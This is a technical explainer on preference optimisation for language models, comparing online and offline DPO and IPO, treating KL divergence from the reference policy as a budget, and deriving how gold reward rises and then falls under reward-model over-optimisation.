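# KL budget and reward in online and offline preference optimisation

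## The two ways of training a model on preferences

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. Someone picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then turn to comparisons, partly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an excellent one.

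A model can be trained on preferences offline or online. Offline training uses a fixed set of compared responses collected beforehand. In online training, each update uses pairs of responses that the current version of the model has just generated. Both methods move the model away from its starting point, and many researchers have studied how much real improvement each method delivers for a given amount of movement.

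### From comparisons to a reward model

For any prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write it $\pi(y\mid x)$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard training pipeline before proposing a shortcut. The pipeline starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the pre-trained model learns to imitate high-quality answers. The resulting SFT policy is also called the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, because later training starts from it and researchers measure drift against it.

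Next, the SFT policy generates two answers to each prompt and human annotators say which they prefer. Each entry in the resulting dataset holds a prompt, a winning response $y_w$ and a losing response $y_l$. It holds no scores. To get from choices to scores, most work relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

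$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When two responses have equal rewards, annotators split evenly between them. If the rewards differ by 1, annotators choose the higher-reward response about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, about 95%. Adding the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, which matters later.

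A reward model is a network that estimates $r$. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number. They train it to give the recorded choices high probability by minimising the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Some groups instead use a preference model, which takes both responses as input and outputs the probability that the first is preferred.

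### Reward minus a charge for drift

The last stage trains the policy to score well on the learned reward without wandering too far from the reference policy. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy itself generates. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy gives more probability to responses that the reference policy would seldom produce. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind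 of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy tends to collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. For a single prompt, dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) gives the full proof.

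The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of the better one under the optimal policy are $e$ to 1, or 73% to 27%. At $\beta = 0.1$, they are $e^{10}$ to 1, about 22,000 to 1. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does the optimal policy, whatever the reward.

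Nobody can compute this policy directly for a real language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Developers have instead approximated it with reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the policy, scores them and updates the policy. The classical pipeline is therefore online, and it takes a lot of compute.

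### Two losses that skip the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the term cancels. What remains for a compared pair is the difference between two log ratios:

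$$h_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training. Putting $\beta h_\theta$ where the reward model's loss had a difference of rewards yields direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\, h_\theta)\big]$$

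This is an ordinary classification loss. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ acts as a reward and is usually called the implicit reward. Each update raises the log probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently puts in the wrong order. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) credits DPO's influence mostly to convenience, because it takes less compute than the reinforcement-learning route and is easier to get working.

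DPO's penalty for drift has little effect when the recorded preferences are unanimous. The loss keeps falling however large $h_\theta$ becomes. Azar and colleagues consider two responses of which annotators always prefer the first. Under Bradley-Terry this requires an infinite difference in reward, so the optimal DPO policy gives the second response probability zero, however large $\beta$ is. Real preferences are rarely so one-sided, but they often look that way in datasets with few votes per comparison. If 80% of people prefer a response and the dataset records three votes, all three will agree about half the time. If it records only one vote, the data will always be unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that the classical pipeline suffers less from this because reward models in practice underfit, so their outputs stay finite.

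Their own proposal, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the reward with something bounded: the probability that a response beats one drawn from a fixed comparison distribution $\mu$, the distribution that generated the data. The KL penalty stays as before. From this objective they derive a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

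The one half arises because each recorded pair counts twice, once in the order winner-loser, where the target for $h_\theta$ is $1/\beta$, and once in reverse, where it is 0. The two squared errors combine into one centred at $1/(2\beta)$. Unlike the DPO loss, this loss reaches its minimum at a finite gap between winner and loser, and rises if the gap widens further. In the example with two responses, starting from a uniform reference policy, IPO ends with the preferred response at 62% for $\beta = 1$ and at 99.3% for $\beta = 0.1$, so $\beta$ again controls how far the policy moves from the reference. However, Azar and colleagues offer little evidence beyond the algebra. They test IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses, not on language models.

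The papers give the target gap in conflicting forms. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed comparison of the two ways of training, prints it as $\beta/2$ in its first equation. This must be a misprint, because the target gap would then widen as $\beta$ grew, whereas the text describes a larger $\beta$ as stronger regularisation. The paper's appendix has $(\beta h_\theta - \tfrac12)^2$, which is the loss above multiplied by $\beta^2$ and has its minimum at the same place. At the paper's default of $\beta = 0.1$, the correct target is 5 and the misprinted one is 0.05. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) uses $(\beta h_\theta - 1)^2$, which is legitimate but rescaled, so a given $\beta$ in that paper is equivalent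 to half that value in the standard form.

### The same loss, offline or online

Neither formula specifies where $y_w$ and $y_l$ come from. In offline training they come from a stored dataset. In their recipe for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues generate the responses with the reference policy, but they expected developers to reuse public datasets, often produced by another model. The distribution that generated the responses can therefore differ from the reference policy, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that in IPO each has its own effect on the optimal policy.

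In online training, the policy being trained generates both responses (on-policy samples), a labeller ranks them, the loss gives an update, and the updated policy generates the next pair. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) present online and offline versions of IPO that differ only in the distribution over which the expectation is taken. The online version treats the sampled responses as given data and does not differentiate through the sampling. The same change of distribution works for DPO. This makes a controlled comparison possible, and Tang and colleagues ran one with the same loss and hyper-parameters for two sources of responses.

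Switching IPO from offline to online data can change the policy it aims for, even though the formula stays the same. Offline IPO seeks a policy that beats a fixed opponent, the distribution that produced the dataset. In online IPO, the opponent is the policy itself, which changes with every update. Calandriello and colleagues prove that if online IPO converges, it converges to the Nash equilibrium of a game between two copies of the policy, each penalised for its own divergence from the reference. The difference is smaller for DPO, because if preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the solution of the original KL-penalised objective is a stationary point of both the offline and online versions.

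### Two routes from the same comparisons

For example, a dataset might contain a prompt asking for a summary of a Reddit post, along with two summaries, A and B, of which the annotator preferred A. Offline training uses this comparison directly in the policy's loss, and the update raises the probability of A relative to B. Online training uses the comparison only to help train a reward or preference model, so A and B never enter the policy's loss. The policy then generates two new summaries of the post, C and D, the learned model ranks C above D, and the update raises the probability of C relative to D.

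The learned reward model supplies the proxy reward, which stands in for what people actually want. Testing whether training helped requires a measure closer to the truth, but collecting enough human labels is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, and its score is the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. Only the proxy's scores were available during training against the reward.

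Tang and colleagues adapted the design by training an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model on existing human comparisons and relabelling the dataset with it. For the offline route, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled data. For the online route, they used the data to train a proxy preference model of the same size. This design allows many evaluations at little expense, but it defines "true" quality as agreement with a particular large model, which may share blind spots with the smaller ones.

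Results are given as a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge, here the gold model, rates the trained policy's response above that of a fixed baseline. The figure depends heavily on the baseline, which here was a policy trained online against the gold model itself, so even 50% would be a strong result. Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training against the proxy lowers the gold reward or the win rate. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Offline training has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same decline can occur because a finite set of comparisons is also an imperfect proxy for people's preferences.

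Tang and colleagues found that online training did better than offline training, which is puzzling because the online route uses no new human judgements. In most reinforcement learning, online methods are expected to win because acting in the environment brings in true rewards that a stored dataset lacks. Here, every label the proxy gives to C and D derives from comparisons that the offline route already uses, and the proxy adds errors of its own. One might therefore expect a tie, or even a small loss for the online route. Azar and colleagues give a formal reason to expect a tie. They show that DPO and the reward-model pipeline, given the same comparisons, have the same optimal policy, provided that the best-fitting rewards are finite. This holds even where the Bradley-Terry model is false.

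Results about optimal policies assume ideal conditions, including good coverage, which means that the responses in the data represent those a good policy would produce. Azar and colleagues show why coverage matters with an example of three responses. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, but the dataset compares only the first two. The IPO loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and leaves the third free. If annotators always prefer the first and $\beta = 1$, a policy with probabilities of 62%, 38% and 0% minimises the loss, and so does one with 6%, 4% and 90%. The second policy may be very poor, since nobody has judged the response it gives 90% of the time. An online learner that moved towards the second policy would soon generate the third response in its training pairs, and the proxy would then have to rank it, though it might do so wrongly.

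## Measuring distance from the reference policy as a budget

Comparing an online run with an offline one requires a common measure of how far each has moved the policy. Training steps are a poor measure because the distance a step moves the policy depends on the learning rate. Tang and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues in using the KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, which is defined the same way for every training method. They treat it as a budget that a method uses up to gain reward, though researchers disagree about whether it suits that role.

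### From whole responses to single tokens

Written out for whole responses and averaged over prompts, this divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The logarithm is natural, so KL is measured in nats. To see how large a nat is, suppose we sample from the reference policy until a response passes some reward threshold, and keep that response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call this rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a share $w$ of the reference policy's responses pass, each of them becomes $1/w$ times as probable as before, and the KL is $\ln(1/w)$. One nat therefore corresponds to keeping the top 37% of responses, 2 nats to the top 14%, and 10 nats to about one in 22,000.

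A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The probability of a response is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the log ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$, and $T$ counts all the tokens, including the marker that ends the response. Averaging each term over the tokens that could come next turns it into a KL divergence between two next-token distributions, which gives

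$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The prefix $y_{<t}$ must be sampled from the trained policy. Measuring the next-token divergences along stored responses would give a different quantity, because the trained policy may rarely generate similar responses.

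### Estimating it from samples

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate the KL from samples. The simplest estimate averages the log ratios of responses drawn from the trained policy. It is right on average but noisy, and with few samples it can be negative, which the true KL never is. A less noisy estimate uses the sum over tokens. The model already computes the probability of every token in its vocabulary when it samples one, so researchers can calculate the next-token KL exactly at each position, and the only randomness left is in which responses are sampled.

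In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) prove that this second estimate is also correct on average, is never negative and never has a higher variance than the plain one. They tested both on GPT-2, a small language model, after training it with DPO to write favourable film reviews. With one response for each of 512 prompts, both estimates centred on 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 for the plain estimate and 0.11 for the exact next-token one. This roughly halves the variance, as doubling the number of samples would.

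Many training libraries use another estimate, which adds $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x) - 1$ to each log ratio. The added term averages zero in theory and keeps every sample's value from going negative. In the same test, this estimate gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. It is unreliable because an occasional response, here an unfavourable review, was far more probable before training than after, which makes the added ratio very large. Two papers that report KL to one decimal place may therefore disagree only because they used different estimators.

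Tang and colleagues used the exact next-token method. They drew 256 prompts from the training set, sampled one response to each from the trained policy, summed the next-token divergences along it and averaged the sums:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{i=1}^{256}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i,y_{i,<t})\big)$$

For a larger policy they used only 32 prompts to save compute, which makes those estimates noisier. Their paper's definition of the divergence for whole responses puts the reference policy's probability on top of the ratio, so the expression's average over the trained policy's responses is minus the KL. But the estimator has the two policies in the right order, so the error probably did not affect the measurements.

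### Direction, length and averaging

KL is not symmetric. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and training leaves a policy that always gives A. The KL of the trained policy from the reference is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In the other direction it is infinite, because the trained policy never gives B. The first direction is the usual measure, so a model can lose much of its variety while using little of its KL budget. Taking up rare answers uses much more, because a policy that always gives an answer the reference policy gave one time in a million is 13.8 nats away.

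Response length affects the divergence because the divergence is a sum over tokens with no negative terms. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 100 tokens has a KL of 1 nat and a response of 1,000 tokens has a KL of 10. If training makes responses longer, the policy's KL can rise even though its drift at each token stays the same. A budget from a task with short answers therefore does not carry over to one with long answers. Dividing by length would remove this effect, but the training objective contains the undivided sum.

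The average KL over prompts doesn't show which prompts the policy drifts on. An average of 2 nats could mean 2 nats on every prompt, or 20 nats on a tenth of them and none on the rest. The average also covers only the sampled prompts, which Tang and colleagues took from the training set. A policy might drift more or less on other kinds of request.

### What a perfectly spent budget buys

How much reward could a given KL buy at best? One case has a tidy answer. Take a single prompt, and suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The optimal policy from the KL-penalised objective multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Writing $m = 1/\beta$, the density of its rewards is proportional to

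$$e^{-r^2/2}\,e^{mr} \;\propto\; e^{-(r-m)^2/2}$$

which is another normal distribution with the same spread, moved up by $m$. The log ratio between the two densities is $mr - m^2/2$. Under the new policy $r$ averages $m$, so the log ratio averages $m^2 - m^2/2 = m^2/2$. The policy gains $m$ in reward and spends $K = m^2/2$ nats, and therefore

$$\text{gain} = \sqrt{2K}$$

If rewards under the reference policy are standard normal, a policy with KL $K$ from the reference can raise the average reward by at most $\sqrt{2K}$. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a short proof. For any policy and any $t > 0$, a standard inequality bounds $t$ times the average reward by $K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{tr}]$. The logarithm is $t^2/2$ for standard normal rewards, so the gain is at most $K/t + t/2$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}$,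 where it equals $\sqrt{2K}$. If the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit is $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

Half a nat of KL thus raises reward by one standard deviation. A gain of two standard deviations takes 2 nats, three takes 4.5 and four takes 8, so each additional standard deviation requires one nat more than the last. This is why Gao and colleagues plot reward against the square root of KL, which makes the ideal case a straight line. The slope of reward against KL, $1/\sqrt{2K}$, equals $\beta$ at the optimal policy. $\beta$ can therefore be read as the reward gain per nat below which training stops moving the policy further from the reference.

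By the same formulas, the best policy with one $\beta$ for all prompts uses $\sigma_x^2/(2\beta^2)$ nats of its KL budget on a prompt whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_x$. A prompt with twice the standard deviation gets four times the KL because selecting among its responses gains more reward, so uneven drift across prompts is not in itself a fault.

Real rewards are not normally distributed far from the mean. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts a gain of ten standard deviations at a KL divergence of 50 nats, but there may be no response that good. The reward in this calculation is also whichever reward the policy optimises. If that is a proxy, the gold reward rises with it only up to a point and then falls, and the fall needs a separate explanation.

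### Best-of-n as a yardstick

A method that does no training at all comes close to this ideal. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. The procedure defines a new policy, and its KL has a simple formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction that score below a given response, so that $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. The largest of $n$ such numbers has density $n u^{n-1}$, which is also the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. The average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$, and so

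$$\mathrm{KL}_n = \ln n + (n-1)\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The table compares the gain from best-of-n, for standard normal rewards, with the largest gain any policy could achieve at the same KL. The last column gives the share of comparisons that best-of-n wins against a single response from the reference policy, when the same reward is used to pick the winner. That share is $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ exchangeable responses is equally likely to be the best, and $n$ of them are best-of-n's samples.

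| $n$ | KL (nats) | Gain (standard deviations) | Limit $\sqrt{2K}$ | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 99.9% |

Best-of-n gets more than 90% of the possible gain in every row. In Beirami and colleagues' worked examples, the win-rate curve for best-of-n is also very close to that of the optimal policy.

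The KL formula is exact only if samples from the reference policy never repeat and their rewards never tie. A language model has a finite number of responses up to any given length, so samples can repeat and the formula is an upper bound. Many papers had used it as an equality before Beirami and colleagues proved that it is not one. They show that if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 16 samples of long text, with $\delta$ at one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

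The formula is less accurate for short answers. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally probable, one good and one bad. As $n$ grows, best-of-n soon returns the good one almost every time, and its true KL levels off at $\ln 2 = 0.69$, whereas the formula gives 1.84 at $n = 16$ and keeps rising. Beirami and colleagues found the same kind of gap with Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as a request for the capital of France, where the formula was already far too high at about 20 samples. Because the error is always an overestimate, published curves that use the formula overstate the KL of best-of-n, and its true trade-off between reward and KL is at least as good as they show.

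### Tracing a curve, with or without a penalty

A trained policy has one KL and one reward, so it gives a single point. To get a curve, researchers usually save copies of the policy (checkpoints) during training and measure both quantities for each. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, KL only increased, so every run covered a range of budgets. Researchers can also repeat training with different values of $\beta$. Amini and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.1, training 18 models with the plain KL estimate in the training loop and 18 with the exact next-token estimate. Models trained with the exact next-token estimate supplied 76% of the points on the joint frontier, and 95% of those below 5 nats. A less noisy penalty seems to have given a better trade-off, at least for a small model and a simple task.

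Tang and colleagues used both methods. For online training, they took checkpoints from runs with one fixed set of hyper-parameters. For offline training, they also varied the learning rate, the value of $\beta$ (0.1, 0.5 and 1) and the number of steps (4,000 and 20,000), then pooled the results to find the best performance offline training could reach at each KL. Pooling gives offline training more chances to do well and may slightly overstate its performance, since the upper edge of a cloud of noisy points tends to lie above the true frontier, especially when there are many points.

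KL can be treated as a budget even when the training objective has no KL penalty, because a policy trained without one still moves away from the reference, and that distance can be measured. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their reinforcement-learning experiments except those that studied the penalty itself. In those, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, which depended only on the KL. The penalty made a run settle at a lower KL, much as stopping it early would have done. They caution that the result may be sensitive to hyper-parameters. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update can move from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting point even without an explicit penalty.

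Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, deliberately drop the KL penalty. They argue that keeping a policy near its starting point can also limit real improvement, and that it is better to correct the reward. Their method adds a bonus to the learned reward to hedge against its errors. They still measure KL, but only to decide how strongly to hedge as the policy drifts.

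### Whether KL is a common currency

Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n under the same proxy reward models and found reinforcement learning "far less KL-efficient". Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward took much more KL to rise and, later, to fall. They attribute the difference to how each method searches. Best-of-n selects only from responses sampled from the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$, so it reached just 10 nats at 60,000 samples. Reinforcement learning builds each update on the one before, and without a penalty its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

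They concluded that researchers should not use KL to compare how much optimisation different algorithms have done. Some changes to a policy increase the KL without affecting reward, while a very small change in the right place can greatly alter behaviour.

The first half of this objection can be made precise by splitting the KL divergence. For a single prompt, the total is exactly the divergence between the two policies' distributions of reward plus the average divergence among responses that have the same reward. Only the first part can raise the average reward. Suppose that the reference policy opens 5% of its responses with the word "Certainly", that the trained policy always does so, and that the opening makes no difference to the rest of the response or to its reward. This habit adds $\ln 20$, or about 3 nats, of divergence, which in the ideal case would be enough to raise the reward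 by about 2.4 standard deviations. Best-of-n adds no divergence of this kind because it selects only by reward, which largely explains why it comes so near the limit. Gradient updates to a network's shared parameters are not guaranteed to avoid it.

A second result from Gao and colleagues is evidence against treating KL efficiency as a measure of quality. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Someone who cared only about the best attainable policy would therefore have chosen reinforcement learning, even though it used more KL.

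The warning is fair, but it does not rule out every use of KL. Equal KL does not mean that two algorithms have optimised the proxy equally hard, or that they run the same risk of over-optimisation. We can still treat drift as undesirable in itself and compare how much reward each method gains for a given amount of it. Beirami and colleagues want KL kept small because a policy close to the reference policy is more likely to keep its other abilities, a link that later work on forgetting examines. If they are right, a method that drifts further than necessary for the same reward is worse in that respect, and its lower frontier correctly shows this.

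In practice, researchers still rank different algorithms by reward and KL together. In *Beyond Importance Sampling*, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their own algorithm, PPO and GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Over three random seeds, they report that their algorithm achieved 14.8% more reward than PPO, with 16.0% less KL than PPO and 53.1% less than GRPO. It is safer to claim that an algorithm is better on both measures than that it has a better ratio of the two. However, the lower KL may mean only that the new algorithm makes fewer irrelevant changes, and it doesn't show which algorithm exploited the reward model more.

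The comparison between online and offline training is more reliable, because Tang and colleagues gave both sides the same loss and the same starting policy. The offline sweep over hyper-parameters makes the match less exact, but in offline training's favour. If one side gets more reward at the same KL, the source of the responses is the likely cause. Training on stored responses might change the policy in more ways that add to KL without raising reward than online training does. That would be part of the effect under study, not an unrelated difference between two algorithms. The design cannot distinguish this explanation from others, because KL does not show which changes to the policy produced it. Comparing peaks avoids this problem, since a peak is the highest reward at any KL, so it makes sense to look at peaks alongside the frontier.

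### Costs outside the budget

KL does not measure compute, and Tang and colleagues state that they did not make compute a main factor in their comparison. The KL axis therefore leaves out the compute that online training uses for its ranking model and constant sampling. Best-of-n uses few nats of KL, but best-of-16 generates sixteen responses for every one that a user sees, for as long as the system is in use. A trained policy needs the extra compute only during training, and afterwards generates one response for each one the user sees.

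The ranking of two methods can depend on whether they are compared at the same number of draws or at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Rewind-and-repeat with a threshold that a quarter of responses pass draws four responses on average, wins 87.5% of comparisons against the reference policy and has a KL divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-4 also draws four responses, but wins only 80% of comparisons and has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats. Lowering the rewind-and-repeat threshold until its KL divergence is also 0.64 nats reduces its win rate to about 74%, below that of best-of-4. Beirami and colleagues leave open how to design a method that does well on compute, reward and KL at once.

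The number of human judgements is also missing, and it limits how much budget is worth spending. Aouad and colleagues model a pool of responses with independent, normally distributed true rewards, of which a share $p$ are suitable answers to any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons to learn from, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The reasoning resembles best-of-n. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other responses, so the best possible result is to pick the best of those. If 300 comparisons bear on a prompt, the useful budget ends at about 6.4 nats, and doubling the number of comparisons adds only 0.7 nats. In tests with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the relation accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.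 But the independence assumption is strong. A real reward model generalises from the responses it has seen to similar ones, so the exact ceiling is less believable than its logarithmic growth.

In the model, this ceiling does not depend on how a method uses the comparisons, so an offline run and an online run that start from the same labels face the same limit. New human judgements can raise it, but scoring new responses with the proxy cannot. The proof also assumes that the choice of pairs to compare uses no information about their rewards, so it does not cover a programme that keeps collecting human judgements on the responses that currently look best.

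## How true reward rises and then falls as the budget is spent

The square-root limit applies to the reward the policy optimises, which in practice is the proxy reward. A proxy's score for a response depends partly on how good the response is and partly on the proxy's error. Optimisation favours high scores whatever their source, so the policy shifts towards responses that the proxy overrates as well as ones that are good. Depending on the kind of error, the true reward then either grows more slowly or falls.

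### Selecting on a score that contains error

Write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, both measured from their averages under the reference policy. In the mildest case the two are independent and normally distributed. Then the average true reward of responses with proxy reward $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u] = u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

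If quality and error both have a standard deviation of 1, half of any gain in the proxy reward is, on average, a gain in true reward. Best-of-16 then raises the proxy reward by 2.5 and the true reward by 1.25, whereas a perfect proxy would raise the true reward by 1.77. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier taxonomy of Goodhart's law. It makes the true reward rise by less than the proxy reward, but the two still rise together, so this kind of error cannot explain a fall in true reward.

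True reward falls only if the proxy's error grows as training moves the policy. Suppose that summaries improve with length up to a point, but the proxy has learned only that longer is better. Let $z$ be a summary's length in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, with $z$ normally distributed under that policy. The proxy reward is $z$, and the true reward is $z - 0.2(z^2-1)$, which is highest at $z = 2.5$. Only 0.6% of the reference policy's summaries are longer than that, so comparisons between summaries from that policy would rarely expose the mistake. Across all the reference policy's summaries, the proxy reward and the true reward have a correlation of 0.96.

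The best policy for this proxy raises the average length by $m$ standard deviations, which uses $m^2/2$ nats. The true reward then averages $m - 0.2m^2$. It peaks at 1.25 when 3.1 nats have been used, returns to zero at 12.5 nats, and is negative beyond that, while the proxy reward rises throughout. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and also use answer length to illustrate it. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

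### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this rise and fall systematically for language models. Their main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and answered general instructions. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They set the reference policy's average reward to zero and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

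As they optimised against each proxy, the gold reward first rose and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL, they found that two formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ formula has the same shape as the length example, where the true reward is $\sqrt{2}\,d - 0.4\,d^2$. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error, not from theory. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

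Both peaks follow from setting the slope to zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak lies at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with gold reward } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(The paper labels its chart of peak scores with $a/(2b)$, which is the peak's position and not its height.) For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, and the peak lies at

$$d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad \text{with gold reward } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

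With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 standard deviations when $d = e^{1.5} = 4.5$, or 20 nats. The gain falls to zero when $\log d = a/b$, at $d = 12.2$ or 148 nats. For best-of-$n$ with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, also illustrative, gold reward reaches its peak of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and the gain falls to zero at 25 nats. Reaching 25 nats would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so in practice only a trained policy is likely to go through the whole decline.

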